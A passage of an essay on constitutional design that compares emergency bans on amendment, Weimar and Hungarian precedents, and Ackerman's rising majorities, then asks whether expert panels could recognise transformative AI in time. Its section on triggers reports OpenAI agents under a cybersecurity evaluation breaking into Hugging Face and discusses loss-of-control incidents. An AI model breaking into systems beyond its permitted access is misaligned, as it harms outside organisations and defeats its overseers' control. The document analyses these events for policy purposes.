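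Abuse of this kind is hard to stop by procedure alone. Vidal-Naquet and Magnon write in *Deux illustrations du déplacement des frontières contemporaines du constitutionnalisme* that the amendments follow the correct procedure but are illegitimate because of their content. Such amendments are also "often difficult to reverse" (Landau and Dixon 2015, *Constraining Constitutional Change*), because undoing them would require the votes of the people who benefit from them.

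Fidesz did not need an exceptional clause, because a two-thirds vote in Hungary's single-chamber parliament could already change any part of the constitution. An aspiring autocrat in such a system already has an easy route. An exceptional clause would speed up revision most in countries with rigid constitutions, but it would also add the most risk there, because it would become the easiest way to change the constitution.

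### Constitutions that close in a crisis

Bans on amendment during an emergency are the opposite of an exceptional revision clause. Gözler (1997), in *Le pouvoir de révision constitutionnelle*, says their purpose is to avoid any revision under the pressure of events. On 10 July 1940, with German troops occupying more than half of France, the French parliament met at Vichy and voted by 569 to 80 to let Marshal Pétain issue a new constitution. The 1946 constitution therefore prohibited revision while foreign forces occupied any part of metropolitan France, and the 1958 constitution has a broader ban.

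| Provision | What closes revision | How far the ban goes |
|---|---|---|
| France, Article 89 | a threat to the integrity of the territory | no revision may start or continue |
| Belgium, Article 196 | war, or parliament being unable to meet freely on Belgian territory | no revision may start or continue |
| Belgium, Article 197 | a regency | protects the monarch's powers and some related articles |
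| Spain, Article 169 | war, or a state of alarm, emergency or siege | no revision may start |
| Portugal, Article 289 | a state of siege or emergency | no act of revision at all |

Bans on amending a constitution during an emergency or occupation assume that people can consent to an amendment only if they can debate it freely. During an emergency the government may censor the press, forbid meetings and detain people, so a large vote for an amendment may reflect intimidation or silence. An occupying army can dictate the result. Under a ban, the government can still use temporary powers to deal with the danger, and the amendment can wait until people are free to argue about it.

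That last step assumes that the emergency will end and the old conditions will return. Wars and epidemics do end, but a paradigm-level shock from technology might not. If AI permanently changed what a government could do without soldiers or civil servants, the old conditions would never return, and a ban would protect rules that no longer worked. This is the strongest reason for treating such a shock differently. The point about consent still applies, though, because people may be just as frightened by a permanent change as by a temporary one.

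No worldwide count of these bans seems to exist. Albert and Roznai, in *Emergency Unamendability*, say only that "many constitutions" have them. In its *Opinion on the Amendments to the Constitution* (2017), on Turkey, the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, named twelve constitutions with such a ban. France and Belgium also have bans but were not on the list. Horváth (2025), in *Emergency Regimes in the European Constitutions*, compares 40 constitutions, excluding countries that are partly in Asia, such as Georgia. At least 13 of the 40, or about a third, have a ban. The true number may be higher, because drafters often put the ban outside the emergency chapter, as in Estonia and Spain, and readers can miss it there. Outside Europe, Brazil and Cambodia have bans, and Kyrgyzstan had one when the Venice Commission wrote its *Urgent Amicus Curiae Brief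 Relating to the Postponement of Elections*.

International law does not require states to ban constitutional amendments during an emergency, and Turkey has no such ban. After the failed coup of July 2016, President Erdoğan declared a state of emergency, detained thousands of people without trial and dismissed more than 100,000 public employees. While the emergency was still in force, parliament passed amendments that gave the president more power. Voters approved them with 51 per cent of the vote in an April 2017 referendum, which a ban would at least have postponed.

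Countries that ban constitutional amendments during emergencies have had mixed results. Ukraine cannot amend its constitution under martial law, which it declared when Russia invaded in February 2022. In November 2025 the United States proposed a peace plan under which Ukraine would write into its constitution that it would never join NATO. The ban gave Ukraine a legal reason not to do so while the fighting lasted, which is close to what the French drafters of 1946 intended. In Brazil, President Michel Temer put an army general in charge of public security in Rio de Janeiro in February 2018. This was a "federal intervention", during which the constitution cannot be amended, so his pension reform, which required an amendment, could go no further that year. He was already short of votes for it, so some Brazilians suspected that the ban suited him.

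The Brazilian case suggests that a president who disliked an expert panel's finding could declare an emergency to trigger such a ban and block the exceptional route.

Albert and Roznai also use an American example to show the drawbacks of both allowing and banning constitutional amendments during an emergency. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, George W. Bush's approval reached 90 per cent. They think an amendment limiting due process for terrorism suspects could well have passed, despite the difficulty of amending the Constitution under Article V. A ban would have prevented that, but it would also have prevented an amendment that helped the country respond.

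### France's unguarded side door

Somebody must also decide when a ban applies, and France has left this vague. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, President François Hollande proposed to put the state of emergency into the constitution and to let the state strip convicted terrorists of their nationality. France was under a state of emergency at the time but had not been invaded. *Amendement n° CL64*, from the deputy Poisson (2016), objected that the president himself had spoken of war and that the circumstances lacked the calm a revision needs. *Amendement n° 39*, from Duflot, Abeille and colleagues (2016), would have extended the ban to states of siege and emergency, but the National Assembly rejected it.

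The ordinary amendment procedure then stopped the revision as effectively as a ban would have. The Assembly passed it in February 2016 by 317 votes to 199, but both chambers have to adopt an identical text, and the Senate changed it. Hollande abandoned the revision at the end of March. Some who had voted for it were probably relieved, but under a single-chamber emergency route with a three-fifths threshold, the February vote would have made it law.

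French judges do not enforce the ban either. In a 1992 decision, the Constitutional Council listed the periods when the constitution cannot be revised, and added the time when a president is using the exceptional powers in Article 16. But in 2003 it ruled that it had no authority to review constitutional amendments (Beaud 2016, *Le cas français*), so the limits hold only if politicians respect them.

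France has a second route, Article 11, which lets the president put certain bills to a referendum. Its history is awkward for supporters of special procedures. In 1962 Charles de Gaulle used it to introduce direct election of the president, bypassing parliament. The Council of State advised against it, most constitutional lawyers thought it irregular, and the Assembly brought down the government. Voters approved the change anyway, and the Constitutional Council declined to review it. *Rapport sur la proposition de loi constitutionnelle visant à protéger la Constitution* (Josende, 2025) shows that this route has fewer safeguards than Article 89, because it can be used even while the territory is threatened or exceptional powers are in use.

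In 2025, Socialist senators proposed barring the use of Article 11 to change the constitution, because the far-right National Rally had said it would use the article that way if it won the presidency. The Senate's law committee rejected the proposal, partly because it thought new wording would be ineffective without a court to enforce it. Drafters of an exceptional clause should expect that a later president may use it for a purpose nobody intended, and that a court may let the result stand because the people approved it.

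### Weimar Germany's two shortcuts

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 Weimar constitution is the standard warning about emergency powers. It let the president use armed force and suspend seven articles on basic rights when public safety was seriously disturbed. The parliament, called the Reichstag, could demand that he withdraw any measure. It did so in July 1930 over a budget that Chancellor Heinrich Brüning had issued by decree, but President Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag and issued the budget again. In 1932 Hindenburg issued about sixty emergency decrees, while the Reichstag passed five laws.

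Another Weimar practice is closer to a revision clause. A two-thirds vote could amend the constitution, and lawyers accepted that the same majority could pass a law that departed from the constitution without changing its text. In October 1923, during the hyperinflation, the Reichstag passed such a law, letting the government override basic rights in economic and social matters. The government used the law to decree a new currency, and it lapsed within weeks, when the coalition broke up. This use of the practice was limited and probably helped.

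Ten years later Hitler used the same method. On 28 February 1933, after a fire at the Reichstag, the government suspended basic rights under Article 48. On 23 March the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94, which let the cabinet make laws on its own, including laws that departed from the constitution. The 81 Communists and 26 of the Social Democrats were absent, most of them in custody or in hiding, but 444 votes would have met the two-thirds threshold of 432 even if all 647 members had been present. Stormtroopers were in and around the building during the vote, and many in the Catholic Centre Party who voted yes had reason to fear the consequences of voting no.

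This is more troubling for designers of revision clauses than the history of Article 48, because a supermajority requirement protects people only while the minority can safely vote no. West Germany drew a narrower lesson and adopted a rule that is easy to copy. Under its 1949 constitution, an amendment must expressly change the text, so that nobody can undermine the constitution through separate laws.

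### Hungary since 2020

Hungary amended its constitution, the Fundamental Law, during the pandemic emergency in 2020. The Venice Commission's *Observatory on emergency situations* records that the government declared a "state of danger" under Article 53. This let the government override statutes by decree. It ended the first state of danger in June 2020 and declared another in November. On 10 November, hours before a lockdown that banned gatherings, the government submitted the ninth amendment to the Fundamental Law, which parliament adopted on 15 December.

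The amendment specified that a mother is a woman and a father is a man. It also made it harder for later parliaments to change the rules for foundations that manage public assets, and it reorganised the emergency powers into the three types Horváth describes: a state of war, a state of emergency and a state of danger. Only the change to emergency powers related to an epidemic. In May 2022 a tenth amendment added war in a neighbouring country to the grounds for a state of danger, and the government declared one the same day, citing Ukraine. Parliament passed further amendments, reaching the fifteenth by April 2025, each while a state of danger was in force.

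The emergency was only partly to blame for this. Fidesz and its ally had the two-thirds majority they needed with or without it, and they had amended the constitution repeatedly before 2020. The emergency made protest harder and took up public attention. The tenth amendment matters more for an exceptional clause, because it shows a government changing the conditions for invoking emergency powers and then invoking them under the new conditions.

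### What the cross-country studies found

Individual cases show that governments can misuse emergency powers, but not how often they do. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have done the most to study this question. In the introduction to *State of Emergency*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) report that about nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions and that at least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2019. In early May 2020, 99 countries were under a state of emergency at the same time.

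*The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2024) compares emergency provisions in 351 current and past constitutions, using an index of six equally weighted components. Three measure how easily a government can declare an emergency, based on who declares it, who must approve it and on what grounds. The other three measure whether the government may then dissolve parliament, suspend rights, and censor or expropriate. Scores run from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more power. Ghana's 1957 constitution scores 0.14 and Hungary's 2011 constitution scores 0.71. Democracies and autocracies have the same average, 0.31.

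The index measures texts, which may differ a good deal from practice. Bjørnskov and Voigt sorted the same constitutions into six families and placed Hungary's in the "strong legislature" family, with West Germany's. That classification fits the text, but a legislature is a weak check on a government that controls two-thirds of its seats.

The best evidence on governments' conduct comes from *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali 2022), which examines 853 declarations and classes 115 of them, about one in seven, as unlawful. A declaration counted as unlawful if the government broke the rules for making it, exceeded its emergency powers or let the emergency outlast its maximum term. Autocracies were more likely to break the rules and, surprisingly, so were countries whose constitution required a second chamber to approve the declaration. A government with more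 rules to follow has more ways to break one, so this finding need not mean that the safeguard backfires.

Part of the pattern reversed during the pandemic. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) reports that unlawful emergencies were then substantially more likely in democracies, and that constitutions giving governments more latitude had a higher risk of unlawful conduct. The finding about latitude counts against a common defence of exceptional routes, that leaders will break the law unless it gives them enough room. But the study links better rule of law with a higher risk too, which is so strange that one should hesitate to rely much on either result.

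Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018) found in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* that constitutional limits seem to affect when governments declare emergencies, and that even governments installed by a coup appear to respond to these limits. According to a later chapter of their book, the more power an emergency gives the executive, the longer countries take to return to their previous level of freedom.

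This evidence applies only partly to clauses that rewrite rules instead of suspending them. The rate of one in seven does not carry over, because governments declare emergencies for floods and riots, often by the decision of one person, while a revision clause might be used once in a century and would normally need a vote in parliament. The finding about incentives is more applicable, and probably understates the problem, because an amendment does not lapse. However, none of these studies covers amendments as an outcome, so this is an inference from how the two devices work.

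### Ackerman's rising majorities

The best reply to the opponents comes from a scheme for temporary powers that the constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman proposed after the September 11 attacks, in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). He expected further attacks and feared that each would produce more repressive laws that nobody would repeal. He preferred to give the government broad powers immediately and make them steadily harder to keep.

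The government could act alone for about a week, until the legislature had met and debated. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for two or three months. After that it would need 60 per cent for the next two months, 70 per cent for the two after those, and 80 per cent for every further period. In a parliament of 300, with everyone voting, the schedule works out like this:

| Stage | Share needed | Votes to continue | Votes that can end it |
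|---|---|---|---|
| First week or so | none | none | none |
| Next two or three months | majority | 151 | 150 |
| Next two months | 60% | 180 | 121 |
| Next two months | 70% | 210 | 91 |
| Each two months after that | 80% | 240 | 61 |

A government with 170 seats could win the first vote alone. It would then need 10 votes from other parties, later 40, and finally 70. Ackerman would also give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, with full access to the government's information, so that the members whose votes the government needs know what it has done. South Africa already has a short version of this schedule. Its National Assembly can extend an emergency once by a simple majority, but any further extension requires 60 per cent.

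Ackerman's schedule would have ended France's long state of emergency only if the top threshold of 80 per cent applied to the Assembly's whole membership rather than to those voting. In December 2016, 13 months after the Paris attacks, deputies extended the emergency by 288 votes to 32, which was 90 per cent of the votes cast but only about half of the Assembly's 577 members. In Hungary, the governing parties held 133 of 199 seats in 2020, so they would have needed seven more votes at the 70 per cent stage, which takes 140.

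Laurence Tribe, who proposed the 1991 amendment on technology, and his colleague Gudridge replied to Ackerman's scheme in the same journal with *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004). They distrust all talk of leaving the Constitution behind in order to save it. David Cole, a civil liberties lawyer, objected that the scheme would let the government detain people without grounds for suspecting them individually. Adrian Vermeule argued in 2006 that the proposal defeats itself, because if legislators are too panicky to resist bad laws, they will not adopt or respect a scheme that restrains them either. Ackerman answered his first critics in *This Is Not a War* (2004), where he restated his fear of "permanent and broad-scale destruction of fundamental rights".

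Vermeule's objection is the hardest to answer, although it applies less to a scheme adopted in a quiet period. A government can also bypass the scheme. During the COVID-19 pandemic, South Africa's government never declared a state of emergency. For two years it instead used an ordinary disaster statute, which let a minister extend the government's powers under it month by month without a vote in parliament.

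Ackerman's scheme partly counts against an exceptional revision clause, because he wanted temporary powers to prevent permanent changes made in a panic. But his main device, a rising vote threshold, could be adapted. Suppose an ordinary amendment takes 200 votes out of 300. After a finding by the recognising body, 180 votes might be enough to adopt a provisional text for one year. Keeping it for a second year would take 200, and making it permanent 210. The special route would save time without permanently lowering the agreement required, much as Finland lets its parliament move faster if more members agree. Opposition control of oversight could also be adapted, by giving the opposition half the appointments to the recognising body, or at least access to all the evidence put before it. The week of unilateral action has no useful equivalent, because no government needs to rewrite a constitution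 within a week.

A provisional amendment can affect the vote on its own renewal, a weakness that temporary powers share only in part. If it changes the electoral system, the members who vote on renewing it may owe their seats to it. The clause would therefore have to exclude changes to elections, terms of office and the courts, even though a technological shock might upset the balance between those same institutions. It would also have to exclude changes to itself, and removing it by the ordinary route should require at least as many votes as its own highest step. Otherwise a majority like Hungary's in 2010 could abolish the 210-vote rule with 200 votes.

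## Whether experts can recognise a transformative development in time

Every version of an exceptional clause, including a provisional amendment with rising majorities, would begin with someone finding that a transformative development has occurred. The clause's main advantage over ordinary amendment and scheduled review depends on experts being able to make that finding early and reliably. Otherwise, it brings the dangers of a shortcut without that advantage. No constitution has tested this, but two companies had an agreement for nearly seven years that depended on a similar finding.

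### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording of the companies' AGI clause through their later statements. Under the clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, which OpenAI's charter defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Only OpenAI could declare that it had achieved AGI, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified*. OpenAI also stood to gain from making that declaration.

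In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial definition of AGI the year before. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Somebody would have had to make a forecast to apply this definition, even though it looks easier to check than the charter's, because the test was whether the systems were able to earn the money. It was also a poor measure of intelligence, because a company might earn $100 billion from a popular but unremarkable product, or nothing from a brilliant system that it kept in the laboratory.

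In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that OpenAI would still declare when it had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), but that an "independent expert panel" would have to verify the claim. They also made Microsoft's rights less dependent on that decision. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 whether or not AGI arrived. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. TechRadar pointed out that the announcement did not specify who would sit on the panel, who would choose them or how they would decide.

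On 27 February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition of AGI and the process for recognising it were unchanged. On 27 April they dropped both. Under the new terms OpenAI pays Microsoft a capped share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, both take this phrase to mean that the AGI condition, which OpenAI had never invoked, is gone.

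The contract is fairly good evidence that such a trigger is hard to draft. The parties had expensive lawyers and direct access to the technology. They tried a general standard, a profit figure and a panel before settling on calendar dates, which supporters of scheduled review would have recommended.

The renegotiation between OpenAI and Microsoft is much weaker evidence about whether experts can recognise AGI, because nobody asked the panel for a judgement. The companies also had commercial reasons to renegotiate. OpenAI was already making deals with other cloud providers, and Foley quotes an analyst who thought Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI. Two companies can also delete an awkward term whenever they both want to, whereas a vague trigger in a constitution would stay until somebody assembled the majority to remove it. In the meantime, courts could give it a more definite meaning.

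### Three kinds of trigger, applied to 2026

Drafters can tie a clause to a measured threshold, an expert judgement or an observed effect, such as an incident or an economic change. The events of 2026 allow a rough test of each. The wordings below are illustrations that nobody has proposed for a real constitution.

| Kind of trigger | Wording | Met in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Measured threshold | An independent evaluator reports that a public AI model has a time horizon of at least 24 hours | Yes, on 20 November |
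| Expert judgement | Independent experts find that AI has at least doubled the pace of AI progress | Arguably, on 5 November |
| Observed incident | AI agents break into an outside organisation's systems without their developer's permission | Yes, in July |
| Observed economic change | Unemployment passes 8 per cent, and the national statistics office blames AI for most of the rise | No |

METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. That would have met the 24-hour threshold on the day of publication, but a model may well have passed it months earlier. In February, METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. If the best models' time horizon had doubled every 3.6 months from then,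 the rate METR later reported, it would have reached 24 hours in early June.

METR could not have certified it then. In May it added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running list of results, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. So when this trigger fired would have depended partly on how long METR took to build a better test.

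MacAskill's panel would look for the start of an intelligence explosion. The closest finding to that in 2026 is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from this, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast.

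On METR's central estimate, the pace of progress had doubled, but AI accounted for slightly less than a doubling. A government that wanted to invoke the clause and an opposition that wanted to block it could both have cited the same report.

Legislators could not have checked the assessment either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A legislature would therefore be asked to relax the rules for changing its constitution because of documents it had not seen. Legislatures face the same problem with intelligence matters, and it may be manageable if a committee can read the secret papers, but the committee would need to include members of the opposition.

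In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A trigger based on incidents would have fired then, four months before either of the other triggers. Incidents are the easiest events to recognise because a victim can report them, but even here the facts emerged slowly. In November the European Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

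The break-in was a serious failure to control AI agents, but it is hard to see which part of a constitution it made unworkable. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that Europe's existing rules were adequate for rogue agents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) left more doubt about whether the EU's AI Act covers models that escape from a test. If it doesn't, legislators can amend the act.

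American unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November, the trade publication HRD America reported, so the economic trigger was far from being met. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune, or about 5,000 a month, too few to stand out in the national figures. Goldman also estimated that data centres had added 319,000 construction jobs above the trend. Economic data would probably persuade the public better than a benchmark, but they are likely to be the last indicator to change.

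In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think changes in people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. If they are right, the effects will build up workplace by workplace, and there may never be a clear moment for anyone to declare a transformative development.

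Their view supports scheduled review for most economic and social questions. I expect it to apply less well to the constitutional dangers, because a determined president could reorganise one surveillance agency around AI much faster than a whole economy could adapt.

### How much the measurements can bear

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of AI progress, so a drafter who wanted a number might well choose it. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, at which a curve predicts that a model has a 50 per cent chance of success. A clause would have to specify that percentage, because the horizon at 80 per cent is shorter.

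Even the 50 per cent figure is an average over tasks with very different success rates. GPT-5 had a 50 per cent time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Several analyses from late 2026 suggest that the trend is more trustworthy than any single value on it:

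- The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's estimates to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people.
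- Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that took people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that took 30. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.
- Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google about real work. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolations were 33 times longer than OpenAI's own figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

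With a doubling every 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 amounts to a little over four months. That would hardly matter to a revision procedure that takes 18 months, like Greece's, but MacAskill's convention lasts only one month. An error of a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months. A clause that tested models on real work instead of benchmark tasks would therefore have been triggered at least a year and a half later, and the delay would be longer if Naam is right that the gap is growing.

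The tests also leave out some of the abilities that matter. METR's new report includes tasks that call for judgement, and the models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Human graders have to assess work like this, so a test becomes less like a simple measurement as it gets closer to the abilities that might upset a constitution.

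METR publishes time horizons only for public models. A developer could keep a far more capable model for its own use without activating a trigger based on these figures. Any serious threshold would require a legal right to test unreleased models.

The obvious solution is to let experts replace the test when it becomes outdated, as MacAskill proposes and as the parties to the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would do with their computation threshold. I think this is right, but it removes much of the appeal of a numerical threshold. If February's figure of 12 hours had doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 68 hours by 20 November. METR reported at most 27 hours, because it was using harder tasks and possibly for other reasons. Whoever chooses between the old scale and the new one is in effect deciding whether a 40-hour threshold has been met.

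### How far experts disagree

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

In November, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human team without any AI. The milestones are different, and automating AI research could come well before automating law or accountancy, so the disagreement is smaller than the gap of some 20 years suggests, though still very large.

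MacAskill wants the panel to act when an intelligence explosion is clearly possible in the near future and before one country dominates, and both conditions require forecasts. A supporter of the clause can argue that the panel only has to recognise what has already happened, which people may agree on even if they disagree about the distant future. That is partly true, but a panel that waited until no forecasting was needed would act too late by MacAskill's standard.

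The record of past forecasts suggests that most panels would recognise a transformative development late. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public did worst, AI experts also underestimated progress but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own errors included a forecast that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 per cent by September.

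The people with the smallest errors in Todd's comparison run the companies that a declaration would affect, and no sensible clause would let them make it. Drafters may therefore have to accept somewhat less foresight in exchange for an independent panel. The comparison also covers only eighteen months, when progress was unusually fast, so a group inclined to predict fast progress was bound to score well.

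Even a specialist can find it hard to tell whether her forecast was wrong. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the longest AI time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. By March she had published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. November's figure of up to 27 hours is close to her original guess, but METR had changed the tasks by then, so it isn't clear whether she underestimated progress in January or overcorrected in March.

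Experts can also change their minds quickly. Before METR's report on Anthropic, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of Lifland's group, gave a 50 per cent chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029. Five days after the report, the whole group had moved their estimates to 2027. Quick updating is desirable in a forecaster but less reassuring in a body that must recognise a transformative development, because much of the change came from one document about one company, and most of the document's key evidence is secret.

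### The panels that already exist

Two official scientific panels on AI began work in 2026, and either could serve as a model for a recognising body.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. The appointments passed 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Members serve in a personal capacity for three years. The panel publishes an annual report and shorter briefs, which the UN cannot edit or veto. Its reports must be "non-prescriptive" and cover only non-military uses of AI. UN News (2026) describes the panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory, and its findings have no legal effect.

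So far the panel has produced a preliminary report, in July, and a brief on the Hugging Face break-in, on 21 September. The accompanying release, the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), reports that three conditions for losing control of AI had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control. It reached these findings in about two months, which is quick for an international body and would be acceptable for most triggers.

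A panel restricted to non-military AI would be poorly suited to a clause like MacAskill's, though, because it could not easily judge whether one country was about to dominate the rest. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members, so it would also be unlikely to stop development on the panel's judgement.

The EU's panel has more legal power. The European Commission appointed its 60 experts in June 2026, for renewable two-year terms, to help enforce the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a simple majority of the panel can issue a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete risk at European level or meets the act's conditions for systemic risk. The act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

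After an alert, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model and request changes. It can also designate the model as a systemic risk, which brings further duties such as reporting serious incidents.

The scientific panel's alert under the EU's AI Act is the closest existing device to what supporters of an exceptional clause have in mind, since a vote by scientists lets a political body use special powers. But an alert concerns a single model, and the powers are already in the Act, so the alert changes nobody's right to amend it. The panel also depends on the Commission for evidence. A third of its members can back a request for information from a company, but the Commission's AI Office may refuse to send it. A government that did not want a revision clause opened could use a similar rule to withhold evidence from the experts.

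The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, model monitoring and self-improving AI, then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes a session on 23 November at which the experts were still working out the scope of their first projects, and it mentions no alert. This is a modest record for a year with several loss-of-control incidents, but the panel was only six weeks old in mid-July and may have judged questions more useful than an alert at this stage.

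### Scientists and the constitutional key

Critics of expert triggers object that unelected scientists should not have the power to open the constitution to revision. Defenders usually reply that the scientists would only certify a fact, as the Montreal Protocol's assessment panels do, and elected representatives would decide how to respond.

The UN panel's brief shows how hard it is to separate facts from judgements. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) accept that the break-in happened. They object that the panel treated it mainly as a problem with AI behaviour rather than as a company's failure to supervise its own tests, for which ordinary liability law has remedies. They also question why the panel chose this incident and call the panel's workings opaque.

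The complaint about framing is somewhat overstated, because the panel's release does call neglected cybersecurity the immediate lesson. But it then describes the training of AI agents as the graver concern, and that ranking is a value judgement. The choice could be decisive for a revision clause, because a failure of supervision calls for enforcing existing law, while a new kind of uncontrollable agent might call for new institutions.

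Scientists may also want particular policies adopted. Two days after the brief appeared, Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, urged the Security Council to support licensing of advanced AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). He is entitled to his opinion, and a rule that excluded every expert with an opinion would leave a poor panel. But he also sits on the EU's panel. If a clause required findings from two bodies as a safeguard, its drafters would want to ensure that the bodies had no members in common.

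My larger doubt about the reply is that a finding would itself carry political weight. Suppose again that an ordinary amendment needs 200 votes out of 300, and that 180 are enough after a finding. Elected members would still cast every vote, but the scientists' decision would let the government pass the amendment with 20 fewer votes.

Drafters could make less depend on the experts' finding by publishing narrow questions in advance, such as whether AI has doubled the pace of AI research, and letting the legislature vote on whether the answers justify opening the exceptional route. They could also let the finding remove delays without lowering any majority. In Greece, for example, it could lift the five-year bar on a new revision but leave in place the requirement for 180 votes in one of the two parliaments.

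## Invoking the clause too early, or never

An expert panel can raise a false alarm, which makes the constitution easier to change when no paradigm-level shock has happened. It can also fail to recognise a real shock, or recognise it too late to help. If drafters demand stronger evidence, the panel will raise fewer false alarms but will miss more real shocks or recognise them too late, so drafters need some idea of how bad each mistake would be.

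### What each mistake costs

Let p be the probability that the shock is real, F the harm from invoking the clause when it is not, and M the harm from failing to invoke it when it is. The expected harm is (1 − p) × F if the panel invokes the clause and p × M if it does nothing. Invoking therefore has the lower expected harm when p is greater than F/(F + M).

If a missed alarm is 20 times as bad as a false one, this threshold is 1/21, or about 5 per cent. The panel should then invoke the clause even when it thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that nothing extraordinary has happened. A panel that thinks the two mistakes equally bad would wait until p passed 50 per cent, and one that thinks a false alarm three times as bad would wait for 75 per cent. If all three panels read the same assessment of AI progress and put p at 30 per cent, only the first would invoke the clause. Much of the argument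 over exceptional clauses is probably this kind of disagreement about how bad each mistake is, with people who worry about another Hungary setting F high and people who worry about an intelligence explosion setting M high.

M is easy to exaggerate because it covers only the extra harm from not having the special route, which may be much less than the harm from the shock itself. Germany amended its constitution within three weeks in 2025, so a missed alarm there might do little extra harm. It could do far more in the United States, where the ordinary procedure is so slow. F, the harm from a false alarm, depends on how the clause is drafted, because wrongly lifting a waiting period does less damage than wrongly lowering the required majority.

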